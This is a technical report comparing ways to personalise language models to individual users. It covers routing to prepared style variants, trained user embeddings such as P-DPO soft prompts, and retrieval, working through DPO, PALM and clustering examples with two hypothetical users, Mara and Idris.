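# Routing, user embeddings and retrieval: comparing ways to personalise language models to individual users

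## Three ways to adapt a language model to one person

A personalised language model bases its response on both the query and data about the user (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*). According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), commercial assistants usually do this by adding notes about the user to the system prompt, the instructions that a service places before a conversation. Researchers have built several alternatives, which differ considerably in what they store about each person.

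Suppose two people ask an assistant how to freeze the top row of a spreadsheet. Mara wants only the menu path, while Idris wants step-by-step instructions that say what he should see after each click. Neither mentions this, so a model with no information about them gives both the same answer, which is a bit long for Mara and a bit quick for Idris. But the service has a user history for each of them, consisting of earlier prompts and conversations and perhaps some ratings.

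With routing, developers prepare a few variants in advance, each of which can be a whole model, a small add-on to a model, or just a style instruction. A router, a predictive model trained only to choose a variant, takes Mara's history and outputs "concise", and the service stores that one word. When she asks about the spreadsheet, the service looks up the word and adds "answer briefly" to the system prompt. Idris's label is "patient", so his prompt gets a different instruction.

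With a user embedding, the service stores a list of numbers for each person. Training adjusts Mara's numbers until the model, given them with her prompts, tends to produce the kind of answer she has preferred before. No single number represents a trait such as "concise". When Mara asks a question, the service gives the model her numbers, followed by the question.

With retrieval, the service keeps the records themselves. When Mara asks about the spreadsheet, the service searches her records, picks a few relevant ones (say, a three-line answer about sorting columns that she rated highly) and adds them to the prompt. Alternatively, a language model summarises her history beforehand in a profile, such as "prefers short answers without preamble", and the service adds that to the prompt.

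### Tokens, soft prompts, adapters and encoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called a token embedding, in a table that covers its whole vocabulary. A prompt of *n* tokens becomes *n* vectors, and all later computation starts from them. The model then outputs a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a response gives the probability of the whole response, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$.

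An ordinary prompt can only use vectors that are already in the model's embedding table. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a few extra vectors before the embedded input and trained only those, keeping all the model's weights fixed. These vectors, called a soft prompt, sit where words would go but don't correspond to any words. For a model with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt five tokens long contained 20,480 numbers. Lester and colleagues trained one soft prompt per task, but training one per person makes it a user embedding. Soft prompts are harder to interpret than ordinary ones. When Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words nearest to their trained vectors, they often found the words they had started from and little else that they could interpret.

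A LoRA adapter changes the weights instead, and trains few parameters to do so. The layers of a model multiply their input by large weight matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) leaves $W_0$ as it is and adds a product $BA$, where $B$ is $d$ by $r$, $A$ is $r$ by $k$, and the rank $r$ is small. The layer then computes $W_0x + BAx$. With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, the original matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter 65,536. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the file for each adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A service can therefore keep a hundred adapters beside one base model, which makes adapters well suited to be the variants in routing.

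Retrieval uses text encoders to find relevant records. A text encoder computes a vector for every token in a passage and then pools them into one vector, often by averaging, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes. The usual measure of likeness between two passages is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training makes these angles meaningful. In the contrastive method that *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) sets out, each training example contains a passage, a second passage that matches it and a third that doesn't. Training moves the matching two closer together relative to the third.

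Similarity search encodes the new prompt and finds the stored vectors closest to it. Comparing the prompt against every stored vector is exact but slow for large collections. Software such as Faiss, described in *The Faiss library* (2024), gives up some exactness for speed by compressing the vectors and searching only part of the collection. For personalisation, the search may also pick up the wrong kind of similarity. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, used an encoder to find users with similar histories and noticed that it often matched them on topic rather than style. Mara and Idris, for example, could be matched because they both ask about spreadsheets.

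### Learning from preference pairs

Much of the feedback that developers train on consists of preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a given user preferred. Many such datasets, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes, assume the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

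The left side is the probability that the person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The reward $r(x,y)$ measures how much they like response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% if the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, and about 88% if it is higher by 2. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten to both doesn't change the probability.

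The older way to use such pairs is to train a reward model on them and then apply reinforcement learning, pushing the language model towards high-reward responses with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that they could skip the separate reward model. The response probabilities that best balance reward against drift have a known form, and rearranging it expresses the reward through those probabilities:

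$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses and is too expensive to compute in practice. It depends only on the prompt, though, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula, and looking for the model that makes the observed choices most probable, gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

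$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}) - s_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i})\big), \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of preference pairs. In pair $i$, $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_{w,i}$ the preferred response and $y_{l,i}$ the rejected one. The score $s_\theta$ is the reward from the formula above without its $Z(x)$ term. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a fixed copy from before this training, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to it. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the model currently ranks more wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report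 that the model can degenerate without this weighting of pairs.

The loss has no variable for the person who made the choice. Applying it to everyone's preference pairs together is pooled fine-tuning, the sensible baseline for any personalised method. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) uses a similar baseline, one LoRA adapter trained on all users, on the reasoning that useful personalisation should outperform it.

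In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when a single reward is fitted to the pooled labels of people who disagree. Suppose ten users label the same pair of responses. Seven always choose the longer response, and three, including Mara, always choose the shorter. The fitted reward predicts a 70% chance that any given user will choose the longer response. This is 30 points too low for the majority and 70 points too high for Mara, and her error grows with the size of the majority. Li and colleagues call this majority voting. The name describes the tuned model's behaviour well enough, but it is slightly too strong for the reward, which captures the vote share and not just the winner. When they ran ordinary DPO on labels from ten annotators, seven of whom they had set to prefer longer summaries and three shorter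 ones, the model wrote longer summaries than it had before.

The same 70% could come from ten people who all mildly favour longer answers but don't choose consistently. We can't tell the two cases apart using pairs without user identities. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) makes the related point that feedback reduces uncertainty about whether someone prefers concise or detailed answers, but their reactions to particular answers still vary even when that preference is known.

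Pooled fine-tuning can also personalise responses to some degree. Kirk and colleagues point out that different people ask different things. A model can therefore learn from pooled data what people who write a certain kind of prompt tend to prefer. If Idris words his questions hesitantly, and other people who did so preferred slower explanations, the model may give him a slower explanation even though it has no record of him.

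### Label, vector or text

The simplest way to sort the methods is by how the service stores information about the user: as a label (routing), a vector (user embeddings) or text (retrieval). The survey by Liu and colleagues instead sorts them by which part of the system changes: the input, the model's parameters or the training objective. Kirk and colleagues separate context-based from weight-based methods. User embeddings are hard to place in either scheme. The survey puts soft prompts under prompting because they enter with the input, while Kirk and colleagues count their embeddings as weight-based because they are learned parameters.

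Sorting methods by what the service stores avoids that confusion. What is stored also affects whether Mara can read her record, correct it or take it to another model. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, argue for text because vectors and adapter weights are opaque and tied to the model they came from, whereas any model can use a written summary and the person it describes can edit it. They were presenting their own text-based method, but the argument seems right, if incomplete. They also concede that raw histories take a lot of time and computation to process, and that language models have trouble inferring preferences from noisy records. A label is readable too. Whether it still works with a different model depends on the variants, since an instruction such as "answer briefly" carries over easily, while a LoRA adapter needs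 retraining.

These three approaches overlap. In a design by Li and colleagues, each user's embedding is a weighted mix of *K* shared embeddings. If each user has one weight of 1 and the rest are 0, the embedding is just a label for one of *K* groups. Spohn and colleagues train a router to output a label, then turn that label into a written instruction for the model. Retrieval systems often store vectors too, but only to find text. A router for personalisation assigns each user to a group, although in other work "router" means a component that picks adapters for each input, regardless of who wrote it.

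The opposite extreme from pooled fine-tuning is to train a separate adapter for every user. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) introduced one such method, OPPU, which stores a person's history in adapter weights that the person could own. OPPU falls outside the three families because it makes Mara's record part of the model itself. It also needs many parameters per user, 4.19 million in the configuration tested in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026).

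Much of each user's adapter is not specific to that user. Sui and colleagues found that 32 directions learned from one group of users' adapters covered 54% to 68% of the energy (roughly, the squared size) of the changes in other users' adapters. Random directions covered under 1%. Some of the overlap probably reflects the shared task, since directions learned from randomly partitioned data also covered a good deal. Directions from real users still covered 14 to 21 percentage points more. Their design shares nearly everything across users and fits eight numbers for each new user, which makes it similar to a user embedding.

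User vectors came first, with recommender systems learning one for each user ID by 2009. In 2021, a method called UserAdapter trained a separate prefix vector for each user of a fixed language model, and another, UserIdentifier, marked each user's input with an identifier that needed no training. The LaMP benchmark of 2023 provided a common set of tests for retrieval, and *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) trained the retrieval component itself. OPPU and P-DPO also appeared in 2024. P-DPO is Li and colleagues' version of DPO, which trains user embeddings and the model together.

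### What the methods can learn from

Ratings are the most direct evidence of what someone wants from an assistant. Kirk and colleagues use a dataset in which people scored up to four responses to their own prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Four different scores give six preference pairs. Liu and colleagues also make pairs from clicks, counting a clicked item as preferred to one that the user saw and ignored. Clicks are weaker evidence because people ignore things for many reasons.

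Texts that a person has written are plentiful, but they are only indirect evidence of the answers that person wants. Mara may well write long emails but want short answers. Stated wishes are easy to use when they exist, but people seldom state everything they care about. Prompts alone are the hardest case, because they don't show what the user thought of any answer. Spohn and colleagues build all three kinds of method for this case, and each relies on feedback from other users to learn which preferences go with which prompts.

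| Signal | Label (routing) | Vector (user embedding) | Text (retrieval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, preference pairs | Show which variant the user scores highest | Train the vector directly | Serve as examples, or feed a profile summary |
| Texts the user wrote | Input to the router | Input to an encoder that produces the vector | Samples to retrieve |
| Prompts alone | Input to a router trained on other users' feedback | Input to a projection trained on other users' feedback | Find similar users whose preferences are on record |
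| Stated wishes | Match to the nearest variant | Enter as ordinary token embeddings beside the learned vectors | Go into the prompt as written |

The content of a preference matters as well as its source. Spohn and colleagues separate style, such as tone, length and formality, from factual preferences, such as allergies, diets and named dislikes. A developer can check a recipe against a nut allergy but has no comparable test for whether an explanation was patient enough. The two kinds of preference also suit different storage methods. A single retrieved sentence can supply the exact allergy, which a router with ten style variants cannot store. A liking for brevity may show up only across dozens of records, which favours methods that compress the whole history.

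The style a user prefers can also vary between queries. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) distinguishes a user's profile, which stays the same across queries, from the preference that applies to the current query. Mara wants three lines about spreadsheets, but she may want three pages about a clause in her employment contract. A stored preference for concise answers would then make the response worse.

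## Building a router that assigns users to fixed variants

To route users, a developer has to prepare the variants, find out which one suits each of a group of training users, train a router to predict this from a user's history, and connect the router to the live service. The first two steps take most of the effort. Spohn and colleagues trained their router in about an hour on one GPU, once they had generated the responses for it to learn from.

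### What each kind of variant costs to add

Style instructions are the easiest variants to add. Adding "be persuasive" takes one line of text and doesn't require training the language model. But the developer still has to find out which training users like persuasive answers, then retrain the router with the extra option.

Each adapter needs its own training run. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for a 3-billion-parameter model, using 1,243 updates on 9,944 prompts for each adapter. They also avoided these runs with a second method, which mixes the next-token predictions of several models, each trained for one quality such as safety, in adjustable proportions. A new mixture needs no training, but all of the models must run for every response.

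A developer can also use another company's model as a variant without training it, but the router needs examples of how people react to that model's answers. *PersonalizedRouter* (Dai, Feng and You, 2025) trained a router on ten models and then added five more. With only a few example interactions for the new models, the router picked the simulated users' favourite answer 32.9% of the time. Full training raised that to 38.3%.

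### Covering many preferences with a few models

A developer can write twenty instructions in an afternoon and drop the ones that don't work. But each candidate adapter requires a training run, so it helps to know in advance which ones are worth training. Kim and colleagues' algorithm, PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), identifies these for preferences that are trade-offs between measurable qualities.

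Suppose one reward model scores brevity and another scores helpfulness. A user's preference is then a pair of weights that add up to 1, such as (0.7, 0.3). The best model $\pi$ for weights $w$ is the one that maximises

$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i R_i(\pi) - f(\pi)$$

where $d$ is the number of rewards, $R_i(\pi)$ is the model's average score on reward $i$, and $f(\pi)$ is an optional penalty for drifting from the starting model. There are infinitely many weightings, but a model trained for (0.7, 0.3) will probably also do well for someone at (0.65, 0.35). PALM therefore looks for a small set in which every weighting has a model nearly as good as one trained specially for it.

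PALM starts by building a grid of weightings. It sets one weight to 1, takes the others from a series that rises by a constant factor, and then rescales each weighting to add up to 1. If the series starts at 0.2 and the factor is 1.4, the possible values before rescaling are 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 and 1, which gives 13 weightings for two rewards. An evenly spaced grid would work badly near the edges. With steps of 0.1, for example, someone at (0.95, 0.05) may end up with the model for (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight.

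Training a model for every grid point would work but could take thousands of runs. The next stage, called lazy search, trains a model only where the existing ones might not be good enough. Once a model is trained, its value at any other weighting can be found from its average rewards by simple arithmetic. The best achievable value at an untried weighting is unknown, but halfway between two weightings it can't exceed the average of the best values at those two.

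For example, suppose there is no drift penalty, and the models trained for (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score 0.80 on their own reward. The first model scores 0.70 on the second reward. At equal weights it therefore scores 0.75, and no model can score more than 0.80. This gap is within a tolerance of 10%, so the search skips this weighting. If any weightings are outside the tolerance, the search trains a model for the weighting with the largest possible shortfall, updates the ceilings and checks again. It stops when every weighting on the grid is within the tolerance.

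The last stage prunes the set of models. It keeps the model that covers the most grid points, then the one that covers the most of the remaining points, and so on until every point has a good enough model. The other models can be dropped.

Kim and colleagues prove that, for tolerances $\mu$ and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the final set $P$ contains for every weighting $w$ a model $\pi$ such that

$$J_w(\pi) \ge (1-2\mu)\,\mathrm{opt}_w - \big(3d\alpha R_{\max} + 2\mu f_{\max}\big), \qquad |P| \le d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

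Here $\mathrm{opt}_w$ is the best achievable value, $R_{\max}$ is the largest total reward, in absolute value, that any model can reach, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest penalty. The proof assumes that each training run finds the best model for its weighting. If a run falls short, the shortfall adds to the error.

The bound on the number of models is very loose. Suppose a developer has two rewards and wants the proportional loss to stay within 10%, so $\mu = 0.05$, with $\alpha = 0.01$. The bound is then $2(2 + 120 \times 4.605)$, or about 1,109 models. Nobody would train that many to trade brevity against helpfulness. Kim and colleagues used much coarser grids, and even for those the bound is far above the number of models they kept:

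| Task | Rewards | Bound on set size | Grid points | Models tried | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 2 | 20 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety Alignment | 2 | 38 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful Assistants | 3 | 108 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | about 71,000 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

The bounds come from putting each grid's settings into the version of the formula that Kim and colleagues prove in their appendix. Lazy search avoids the most training when there are many rewards. On HelpSteer it avoided 99.9% of the possible training runs, but on the maths task it sometimes trained a model for all 13 grid points.

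The performance guarantee is also of little use at these settings. On the maths task, it guarantees at most 20% of the best achievable value, even before subtracting the second error term. Kim and colleagues also tuned the tolerances without enforcing all of the theorem's conditions. The measured results are a better reason to use PALM. On HelpSteer, PALM's five models lost up to 6.8% across 50 test weightings, compared with a model trained for each weighting. Five models at evenly spaced weightings lost up to 14.6%, and five at random weightings up to 41%. PALM trained about twice as many models to find its five, so this comparison favours it somewhat. However, an evenly spaced grid with the same search and pruning and a similar number of runs also generally did worse.

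It's less clear how well this carries over to style. The four HelpSteer rewards were coherence, safety, code readability and a score named Prometheus. Kim and colleagues chose them from 19 for being weakly correlated, after excluding the scores for verbosity and complexity, which are the ones that Mara and Idris would care about most. (The maths task did include brevity.)

PALM picks the variants but doesn't infer which one a given user needs, so a service that uses it still needs a router or some other way to match users to variants.

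It helps to avoid near-duplicate variants, which are easy to create because behaviour doesn't change smoothly with the weights. Kim and colleagues give an example from the Safety Alignment task, where the prompt asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The model for equal weights and the model for (0, 1) gave almost the same reply, that it isn't wrong, so a set with both would offer users little extra choice. PALM instead picked (0.70, 0.30), and that model replied that people generally consider it wrong, an answer that neither extreme gave. This is only one prompt, but developers can easily check for near-duplicates by giving every variant the same few dozen prompts and comparing the answers.

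### Choosing style axes

Spohn and colleagues used style instructions, which required no training, but they still had to decide which styles to offer. Language models proposed candidate traits, and after some editing by hand the list had 112, including "verbose", "playful" and "hedged". An LLM judge then scored 10,000 chatbot responses on each trait.

Next they dropped the 24 traits on which nearly all responses got similar scores, since these would hardly help tell responses apart. To find overlaps among the other 88, they used principal component analysis, which finds groups of scores that rise and fall together. A comparison with random data suggested at most 12 real groups. They kept ten and based each axis on the traits most strongly tied to its group. "Verbose", "depth-oriented" and "elaborate" were in the same group, with "terse" at the opposite end, so one axis covers all four.

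The ten axes were persuasive, elaborate, casual, prescriptive, gentle, collaborative, emotionally neutral, acknowledging uncertainty, assuming no prior knowledge, and presenting multiple perspectives. Each axis gives two variants, one whose responses follow the trait and one whose responses avoid it, for 20 in total.

This procedure uses no data about users, so it can find how responses differ but not whether users disagree about those differences. Users might all want the same thing on one of the ten axes, and that axis would then add two labels for the router to confuse with the others. A developer with real ratings could check each axis for disagreement before including it.

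### Labelling the training users

The router needs examples of users together with the variant that suits each one. Spohn and colleagues' training users are simulated, each with a hidden style preference, and the developer can get a simulated user's score for any response. For each user and each axis $j$, a language model writes a response $y_j^+$ that follows the style and a response $y_j^-$ that avoids it. With $s_u$ for the score that user $u$ gives, the margin and the label are

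$$m_j = s_u(y_j^+) - s_u(y_j^-), \qquad \ell_u = \big(j^*, \operatorname{sign}(m_{j^*})\big), \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j |m_j|$$

Suppose Mara rates an elaborate answer 3 out of 10 and a terse one 9, a margin of −6. She rates a casual answer 7 and a formal one 5, a margin of +2, and her other margins are smaller. Her largest margin in absolute size is the −6, so her label is "elaborate, negative", which becomes the instruction to avoid being elaborate. Idris's largest margin might be a positive one for assuming no prior knowledge.

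The paper's formula uses the judge's score for how strongly a response shows trait $j$, not the user's score. This can't work as written, because the judge's score doesn't depend on the user and everyone would get much the same label. In the accompanying text, the simulated user scores the responses, and this report follows that reading.

Spohn and colleagues compared this rule with three others. Each gain below is how much higher, on average, users scored Qwen-3.5-27B's routed response than its unpersonalised one.

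| Labelling rule | What the router learns to predict | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Score regression | The user's scores for all 20 styles | 1.33 |
| Highest score | The single style with the highest score | 1.17 |
| Margin | The axis with the largest gap, and its direction | 1.11 |
| One-sided | The axis whose "follow" response scores furthest from the middle of the scale | 0.49 |

The one-sided rule halves the number of responses to generate but loses more than half of the gain. Without the opposite response for comparison, a high score for a persuasive answer may only mean that the user liked it. The ranking was similar on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where regression gained 0.76, margin labels 0.65 and one-sided labels 0.25.

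Regression did best, but Spohn and colleagues point out that it needs numerical scores, which are harder to collect than comparisons or rankings. The margin rule also needs numerical scores to find the largest gap. The highest-score rule needs only the user's favourite response, and it did about as well as the margin rule. It therefore seems the better choice for labels from real people, although 20 responses is a lot to read.

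An oracle router, which was given each user's true preference, gained 1.93. Spohn and colleagues conclude that closing the gap requires richer labels. Their results only partly support this, because regression closed about a quarter of the gap between margin labels and the oracle. Some of the rest may be impossible to recover from the histories, which contained only two prompts per user.

### Training and serving the router

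The router is a classifier built on ModernBERT, a pretrained text encoder. It takes the text of a user's earlier prompts and outputs a probability for each of the 20 labels. Training on 4,000 users took three passes through the data, with a loss that rewards a high probability for the correct label. Producing the labels took more work than training, because it meant generating and scoring 20 responses for each user, or 80,000 in total.

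In the live service, the router runs once per person, and again only when the history has grown enough to change the label.

### Clustering users instead of labelling them

A developer without scores for each variant can group users by whatever data is available and prepare one variant per group. The usual method is K-means. It starts with *k* centres, assigns each user's vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its users' vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The resulting groups may be unrelated to what users want.

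In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) tested how much the quality of the groups matters. Their method, P-GRPO, uses clusters to train a single model rather than to assign users to variants. Ordinary GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the batch average. P-GRPO instead compares each response with the past rewards of the user's cluster, so that groups whose preferences are hard to satisfy don't lose influence on training.

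The main test was film recommendation. The model was given a person's age, gender, occupation and viewing history and had to pick the film the person watched next. With ten clusters based on the demographic data, accuracy was 75.7% for P-GRPO and 71.9% for GRPO. When Wang and colleagues replaced half of the cluster labels with random ones, P-GRPO's accuracy fell to 74.3%. With entirely random labels it was 72.0%, nearly the same as GRPO's. Another comparison in the same paper has a smaller difference between the two methods, 65.8% against 63.8%.

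Random assignment is also a useful control for any router. If users do just as well with randomly assigned variants, the router's assignments aren't helping them, even if the clusters look sensible.

The number of clusters mattered less for average accuracy, which stayed between 75.2% and 76.1% for anything from 5 to 25 clusters. Differences that small may well be noise, since putting everyone in one cluster should have been equivalent to using random labels, yet those two results differed by a full point. Splitting users too finely did make accuracy more uneven. The gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters was 6.9 points with 20 clusters and 26.9 points with 50. Small clusters supply little training data, and their accuracies also vary more by chance. The silhouette score, a standard measure of how well separated clusters are, had also pointed to 20, so it may be a way to choose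 the number with little compute.

### Routing among whole models

Dai and colleagues' router chooses among ten whole models for each query, so Idris might get one model for spreadsheets and another for news summaries. It represents users, tasks, queries and models as nodes in a graph, with links that record past interactions. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's vector using its neighbours' vectors, so a user's vector comes to reflect that person's past choices without any written profile. The router then scores the possible link between the new query and each model, and picks the model with the highest score.

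In one test with nine simulated users, who differed in how they weighed quality against price, the router earned an average reward of 0.255. The best competing router earned 0.221, and a perfect one would have earned 0.304. In a second test, language models played users with different profiles and chose their favourite of ten answers. With nine users, the router predicted the favourite 44.7% of the time, compared with 40.7% for the best competitor. With about a thousand users, the figures were 31.3% and 19.6%.

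Dai and colleagues also recruited 40 people, who picked their favourites among the ten models' answers to 80 queries. The router predicted these favourites correctly 43.8% of the time, and the best competitor 41.3%. None of the competing routers model individual users, so doing so added only 2.5 points. Most of what the router could predict about these people's choices seems to have come from the queries and the models. Given a few interactions from each user left out of training, the router slightly beat the best competitor at predicting favourites (31.3% against 29.4%) but did worse on the trade-off between quality and price (0.070 against 0.101).

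Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, do without training users altogether. Their system, CUPID, helps one person find one model to keep using. In each round two models answer the same prompt and the person picks the better answer. With ten models there are 45 possible pairs, so the system has to choose its comparisons carefully. For each model $m$ it keeps an estimate $\hat\mu_m$ of how useful the model is to this person, along with the uncertainty $\hat\sigma_m$ of that estimate. In the basic version, it then ranks the models by

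$$\mathrm{UCB}_m = \hat\mu_m + \beta\,\hat\sigma_m$$

A model can rank highly because it has done well or because the user has hardly tried it, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how much the second reason counts. The estimates come from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives similar models similar estimates, so one comparison also provides evidence about models that weren't part of it. The full version makes separate estimates for several hidden objectives, which might correspond to things like cost or brevity, and averages them with weights that change after every choice. Users can also type a remark such as "I need a cheap model", and a language model flags the matching options to raise their scores. The search stays within the user's limits on money and rounds.

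CUPID could in principle also search among style instructions. It doesn't need the 80,000 labelled responses, but every user has to complete the comparisons, whereas a trained router can assign a user after only a couple of prompts.

### Wrong labels and users who fit no variant

Wrong labels probably do more harm in routing than they did in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the clusters only affected training. A misrouted user gets the wrong instruction in every conversation until the label changes. Some mistakes are also worse than others. If Mara gets "elaborate", she is worse off than with no personalisation, while "gentle" might make little difference to her. The classifier's loss penalises these two errors equally. Score regression penalises a high predicted score for a style Mara dislikes more than a near miss, which may be part of why it did better.

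None of the 20 labels means "no instruction", so a user without strong preferences still gets a label from whichever axis happened to have the largest gap. Adding the unmodified model as another variant would fix this, and the service could also use it whenever the router's highest probability is low.

Other users have preferences that no variant covers. If Mara wants answers that are both short and formal, a single label can give her only one of the two. This problem can be measured for trade-offs between rewards, where Kim and colleagues' five HelpSteer models lost 1.1% for the average test weighting and 6.8% for the worst. These figures only cover people whose preferences are some mix of the four rewards, not someone who wants, for instance, more humour. Wang and colleagues add that people near the boundary between two clusters may get poor results from either.

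They recommend letting users see which group they are in, change it and opt out. This is easy with routing because there is only one label to show. Kim and colleagues suggest going further and offering the variants as a menu of presets. People find it hard to say what weights they want, but easier to judge example responses. Someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may still dislike the model trained with weights of 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.25 for harmlessness. A menu needs no router and no labelled training users, but it only helps people who open it and try the options. A developer could combine the two by letting the router choose the initial setting and letting users change it from the menu.

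## Training user embeddings with preference optimisation

A router can only choose among prepared variants, whereas training can place a user embedding anywhere in a continuous space. But the language model must first be trained to interpret the embeddings. P-DPO, Li and colleagues' method, is a simple, complete example of this approach, and most other designs differ from it in how they obtain the embedding or how they use it.

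### The user model

P-DPO trains two things together: a LoRA adapter on the language model, and a user model that turns a user's ID into a soft prompt. In one version of the user model, each person has a separate offset from a shared starting point. In the other, each person's embedding is a weighted mix of $K$ shared components:

$$e_u = V w_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k} V_k$$

Each component $V_k$ is a soft prompt, ten tokens long in most of the experiments, and $w_u$ is a list of $K$ weights for user $u$. Training adjusts both the components and the weights. All users share the same components, so Idris's labels help to shape the components in Mara's mix. The model receives $e_u$ first, then any text that describes the user, and then the prompt.

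The table of weights has an extra row, $w_0$, which produces the generic embedding $e_0$. The model uses $e_0$ for any user who doesn't have their own row.

### The two-part loss

The P-DPO loss applies the DPO loss twice to every preference pair, once with the embedding of the user who labelled it and once with the generic embedding:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\alpha \log \sigma\big(\Delta_i(e_{u_i})\big) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(\Delta_i(e_0)\big)\Big]$$

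$$\Delta_i(e) = s_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}; e) - s_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i}; e)$$

Here $u_i$ is the user who labelled pair $i$, and $s_\theta$ is the DPO score from before, except that the model in training, but not the reference model, also takes the embedding $e$ as input. $\Delta_i(e)$ measures how strongly the model in training favours the preferred response when given $e$.

The first term trains the model on each user's preferences. The second term does not use the labeller's identity, so it trains $e_0$ on everyone's choices, much as in pooled fine-tuning. This makes $e_0$ a reasonable default for new users.

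The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms in training. At $\alpha = 0$ the first term disappears and the users' own weights never change, which leaves pooled fine-tuning with one soft prompt for everybody. At $\alpha = 1$ the second term disappears, and nothing trains the model to work with $e_0$ alone. When Li and colleagues tried $\alpha = 1$, accuracy on the training users rose from 91.0% to 93.5%. Accuracy with $e_0$ on other users fluctuated greatly during training, although it ended close to where it did with $\alpha = 0.5$. They used 0.5 in their main experiments.

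### A worked example with one preference pair

Suppose there are two components and three users: Mara, Idris and Noor. All three compare a short and a long answer to the spreadsheet question. Mara chooses the short one, and Idris and Noor choose the long one.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the first component makes the model favour the short answer and the second makes it favour the long one, by equal amounts. The score difference in favour of the short answer is then $w_1 - w_2$. Everyone starts at (0.5, 0.5), so the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a step size of 1, the losses for the three labels added up, and everything except the weights held fixed, one training step gives:

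| Row | Choice | Weights after one step | Predicted chance of choosing the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | Short | (0.75, 0.25) | 62% |
| Idris | Long | (0.25, 0.75) | 38% |
| Noor | Long | (0.25, 0.75) | 38% |
| Generic | One short, two long | (0.25, 0.75) | 38% |

Mara's label pushes her weights towards the first component, and Idris's and Noor's labels push theirs towards the second. The generic row gets all three pushes, two of which cancel, leaving one towards the long answer.

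If training continues on the same labels, the generic weights settle at about (0.15, 0.85), where the model predicts a one-in-three chance of the short answer, matching its share of the votes. Mara's weights keep moving apart, because a larger gap always slightly raises the predicted probability of her choice. In real training, the components and the language model change at the same time, so one user's label can affect everyone else's answers.

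### What P-DPO learned

Li and colleagues' experiment with ten annotators who disagreed about length is a larger version of this example. They measured accuracy as how often the model gave the higher score to the summary that the annotator preferred. Accuracy was 58.9% with pooled fine-tuning and 91.1% with P-DPO using five components. For the three annotators in the minority, it rose from 25.1% to 94.8%. It did not improve for annotators outside the training set, as expected, since they all got $e_0$.

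With separate offsets, a soft prompt of one token did almost as well as one of ten (88.8% against 91.0%). Cutting the number of components from five to two lowered accuracy more, to 72.8%. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater flexibility of a larger set. But two components should have been enough for the two kinds of annotator, as they are in the worked example, so the drop probably came from a problem in training. It seems safer to choose more components than the number of groups one expects.

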